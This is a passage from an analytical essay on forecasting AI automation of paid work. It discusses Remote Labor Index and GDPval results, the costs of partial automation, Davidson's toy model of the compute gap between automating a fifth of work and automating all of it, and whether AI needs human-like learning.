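The best agent in October 2025, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent. Across all agents, evaluators found poor quality in 46 percent of submissions, missing parts in 36 percent and corrupted or unusable files in 18 percent. Failures included a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes.

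By July 2026 the best rate had risen to 15.8 percent, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3 percent. The first published figure for Fable 5 was 16.1 percent. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, American export controls had interrupted that test after 218 projects, and counting the missing 22 as failures would have given 14.6 percent.

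Better models explain only part of the increase. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that agents originally had a budget of at most $30 per project. The newer agents had $50, or $150 for Fable 5, along with up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. A second AI also criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the agent revised its work in response.

Davidson's definition requires automation to be profitable, and on these projects as a whole it probably isn't yet. If Fable 5 spent its full budget every time, each acceptable project would cost about $950 ($150 ÷ 0.158), compared with an average freelance price of $633. Someone would also have to pick out the acceptable ones. A firm could do much better by using the AI only for the kinds of project it does well.

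### GPT-5 scored 39 percent on one test and 1.7 percent on the other

GPT-5 took both tests, so a difference between models can't explain the gap between its scores. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* points to the content and context of the tasks. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, whereas the Remote Labor Index has many more projects in design, audio, video and 3D modelling. Agents often can't check this kind of work properly. For example, GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

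A whole project can also fail because of one bad part. If a project has ten parts and the AI gets each one right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, it completes 2.8 percent of such projects. At 83 percent per part, it completes 15.5 percent. These completion rates are close to the real automation rates, but failures of single parts can't be the full explanation. Longer projects presumably have more parts, yet the Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer.

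That finding is evidence that AI's abilities are uneven. Models can't yet reliably transcribe music or try out a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finish in minutes some digital art and programming tasks that would take a person hours. So we can't assume that an AI that can do one job can also do every job people find easier.

The 15.8 percent automation rate also isn't directly comparable to Davidson's 20 percent, because the index weights all projects equally and he weights tasks by pay. Manus completed 2.5 percent of the projects but earned only 1.2 percent of the total value of all projects ($1,720 of $143,991), though with only six successes, this difference could be due to chance. The index also leaves out projects that require working with a client or a team.

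In another respect, the Remote Labor Index is too strict. An agent that did a fifth of the work on every project but finished none would score zero, even though it might have reached partial automation by Davidson's definition. GDPval probably overstates how close AI is to partial automation, while the Remote Labor Index could overstate or understate it.

Both sets of results also predate GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls it the world's best model at using a computer. Earlier agents lacked this skill, which held them back on freelance projects.

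### When doing part of a job is not worth it

The best argument for a narrow gap starts from how awkward it is to automate part of a job. Davidson's example is giving a presentation, which involves learning about the subject, planning, writing, checking for errors and speaking. An AI that can write a presentation from a suitable plan isn't much use if someone has to spend an hour formatting the plan for it. Firms might therefore get little from AI until it can do nearly the whole job. If most jobs also need similar abilities, AI could become capable of most of them at about the same time.

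GDPval provides an estimate of how much this awkwardness costs. An average task took an expert 404 minutes, and GPT-5 finished 90 times faster. But an expert needed about 109 minutes to review its work and, 61 percent of the time, then had to do the whole task anyway. The expected time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

The AI therefore cuts the expert's time by only 11 percent. With GPT-4o, which produced good enough work only 12.5 percent of the time, the expert would have been better off working alone. On these figures, an AI as fast as GPT-5 saves time only if it succeeds in more than about 28 percent of attempts.

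Davidson illustrates the argument for a narrow gap with a toy model. There are 100 low-level tasks, each job needs 90 of them, and AI becomes useful in a job only when it can do at least 80 of those 90. AI learns the tasks one at a time in random order. If each job needs a random selection of 90, the results are as follows.

| Low-level tasks AI can do | Jobs where AI is useful | Jobs AI can do completely |
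|---|---|---|
| 80 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 85 | 0.6% | Almost none |
| 87 | 12% | Almost none |
| 88 | 34% | Almost none |
| 89 | 71% | Almost none |
| 90 | 100% | Almost none |
| 99 | 100% | 10% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

AI that can do 80 of the 100 tasks is useful in almost no jobs, but at 90 tasks it is useful in all of them. It passes the 20 percent mark with the 88th task, when 12 tasks remain, because it is then useful in about a third of jobs and does nearly 90 percent of the work in each.

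Suppose the 100 tasks are spread evenly over 8 orders of magnitude of compute. If AI could take over each task as soon as it learned it, the gap between 20 and 100 tasks would be 6.4 orders of magnitude. With the practical barriers, the gap is only about 1 order of magnitude. This doesn't require a human-like learner. Even if AI learned every task separately and inefficiently, the gap would still be narrow, because partial automation would arrive so late.

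However, the result depends on the last tasks being no harder than the others. Suppose two of the missing tasks are noticing what a colleague wants and remembering a correction next month, and each takes 2 orders of magnitude more compute than everything before it. The gap is then 4.8 instead of 1. Davidson's list of AI's strengths suggests that AI won't learn tasks in random order, and that the tasks it is worst at will probably come last.

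The toy model also assumes that all jobs draw on the same 100 tasks. If office jobs need one set of tasks and manual jobs another, nearly all office jobs could become automatable at about the same time, while manual jobs still could not be automated. Office work makes up far more than a fifth of pay, so the gap between automating a fifth of work, measured by pay, and automating the rest would include all the progress needed to get from office tasks to manual ones.

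Finally, a threshold of 80 out of 90 seems too high for some jobs. The customer support assistant described earlier only suggested replies, but agents who used it solved 15 percent more problems per hour. Where partial automation is that easy, it can begin long before AI can do the whole job.

### Why build a practice environment for Excel?

In his December 2025 essay on AI progress, Patel argues that companies would have little reason to build practice environments for skills such as using Excel if models were about to learn on the job. He describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. Part of the biologist's work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. The AI researcher answered that image classification was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel thinks human workers are valuable because nobody has to build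 a separate training process for every small part of their job, and that the researcher's answer misses this.

The strongest reply is that software can be copied. Even a company with a human-like learner might prefer to teach it Excel once, thoroughly, and sell copies that already know it, rather than have millions of copies each learn it at a customer's expense. Practice in many different environments might also make a model better at learning in general. GPT-3's developers trained it only to predict the next word, but it could pick up some new tasks from a few examples in its prompt.

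This reply works well for Excel, which many people use, but much less well for the biologist's slides. Suppose it costs $100,000 to build an environment for recognising macrophages on slides prepared the way her laboratory does it. If she spends 100 hours a year recognising them at $50 an hour, the work is worth $5,000 a year. Training a model specially for the task would not be worth the cost, whereas a human-like learner could pick it up from her in an afternoon.

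Developers can afford to automate common tasks one at a time, but automating rare ones requires an AI that learns cheaply. If common tasks make up 20 percent of pay, partial automation can happen without a human-like learner. In that case, Patel's argument is weak evidence about what AI companies expect, but his macrophage example is a good reason to doubt premise 5.

### Several missing abilities or one?

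Ege Erdil is a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, he argued that AI still lacked several separate abilities it would need to replace a remote worker, such as acting independently and staying coherent over long tasks. He said AI had gained a major new ability about every three years, first complex games, then language, then reasoning.

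The largest training runs grew roughly fourfold a year over that period, so three years of growth added about 1.8 orders of magnitude of physical compute. If AI reached the 20 percent mark with two abilities still missing, and each required another 1.8 orders of magnitude, the gap would be 3.6. This estimate is close to Davidson's best guess of 4, but it extrapolates from only three advances, and extra compute may not have caused them.

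The missing abilities may also have a common cause. An AI that could learn from its own mistakes might get better at using software, finishing long projects and following a client's taste all at once. The Center for AI Safety saw newer models improve at jewellery design, animation and floor plans together, though these skills have little in common for a human trainee. All three of Fable 5's example projects still fell short of what a client would accept, so AI can improve in several fields at once and remain below a professional standard in each.

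### Which kind of learner comes first?

Suppose researchers build a human-like learner before AI reaches the 20 percent mark. They teach it some easy jobs, and copies of it then learn the rest. In the worked example, the gap is only 0.08 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.2.

Suppose a broad but weak learner comes first, one that knows a great deal but needs far more practice than a person to learn anything new. It reaches 20 percent by doing work that is common, well recorded and easy to check. The size of the gap then depends on how developers automate the rest.

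| AI at the 20 percent mark | How developers automate the rest | Gap (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like learner | Copies learn the remaining jobs as people do | 0.08 |
| Broad but weak learner | Copies use 1,000 times as much practice as a person for each job | 2.2 |
| Broad but weak learner | They train a human-like learner whose shared learning takes 1,000 times as much compute as the weaker AI | 3.1 |

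The table leaves out the case, described earlier, in which developers are waiting for an idea rather than for more compute.

The compute required for full automation also limits how wide the gap can be. Davidson's best guess for the gap is 4 orders of magnitude, but it falls to 2 or 3 if full automation requires only 1e30 FLOP and rises to 5 or 6 if full automation requires 1e38 FLOP or more. The gap is narrower in the first case because he thought the systems of 2022 were far from the 20 percent mark, which leaves less room between that mark and full automation.

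Mazeika and colleagues think an AI that could automate all current remote work, without being tuned to those tasks, would probably have general skills like a person's and could take on new jobs as they appeared. This is plausible because remote work includes so many rare tasks. It is much less plausible for an AI that automates only a fifth of paid work, because developers can choose tasks that are common and easy to train an AI to do.

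The systems of 2026 look more like the broad but weak learner. Their abilities are very uneven, and their developers still train them skill by skill. But Astra's efficient play in unfamiliar games suggests that they are becoming better learners too. An AI might therefore be close to human-like learning by the time it reaches 20 percent, even if it could have reached 20 percent without such learning. Premise 5 would then be true of that AI, and the gap could be narrow, because the two advances happened to coincide.
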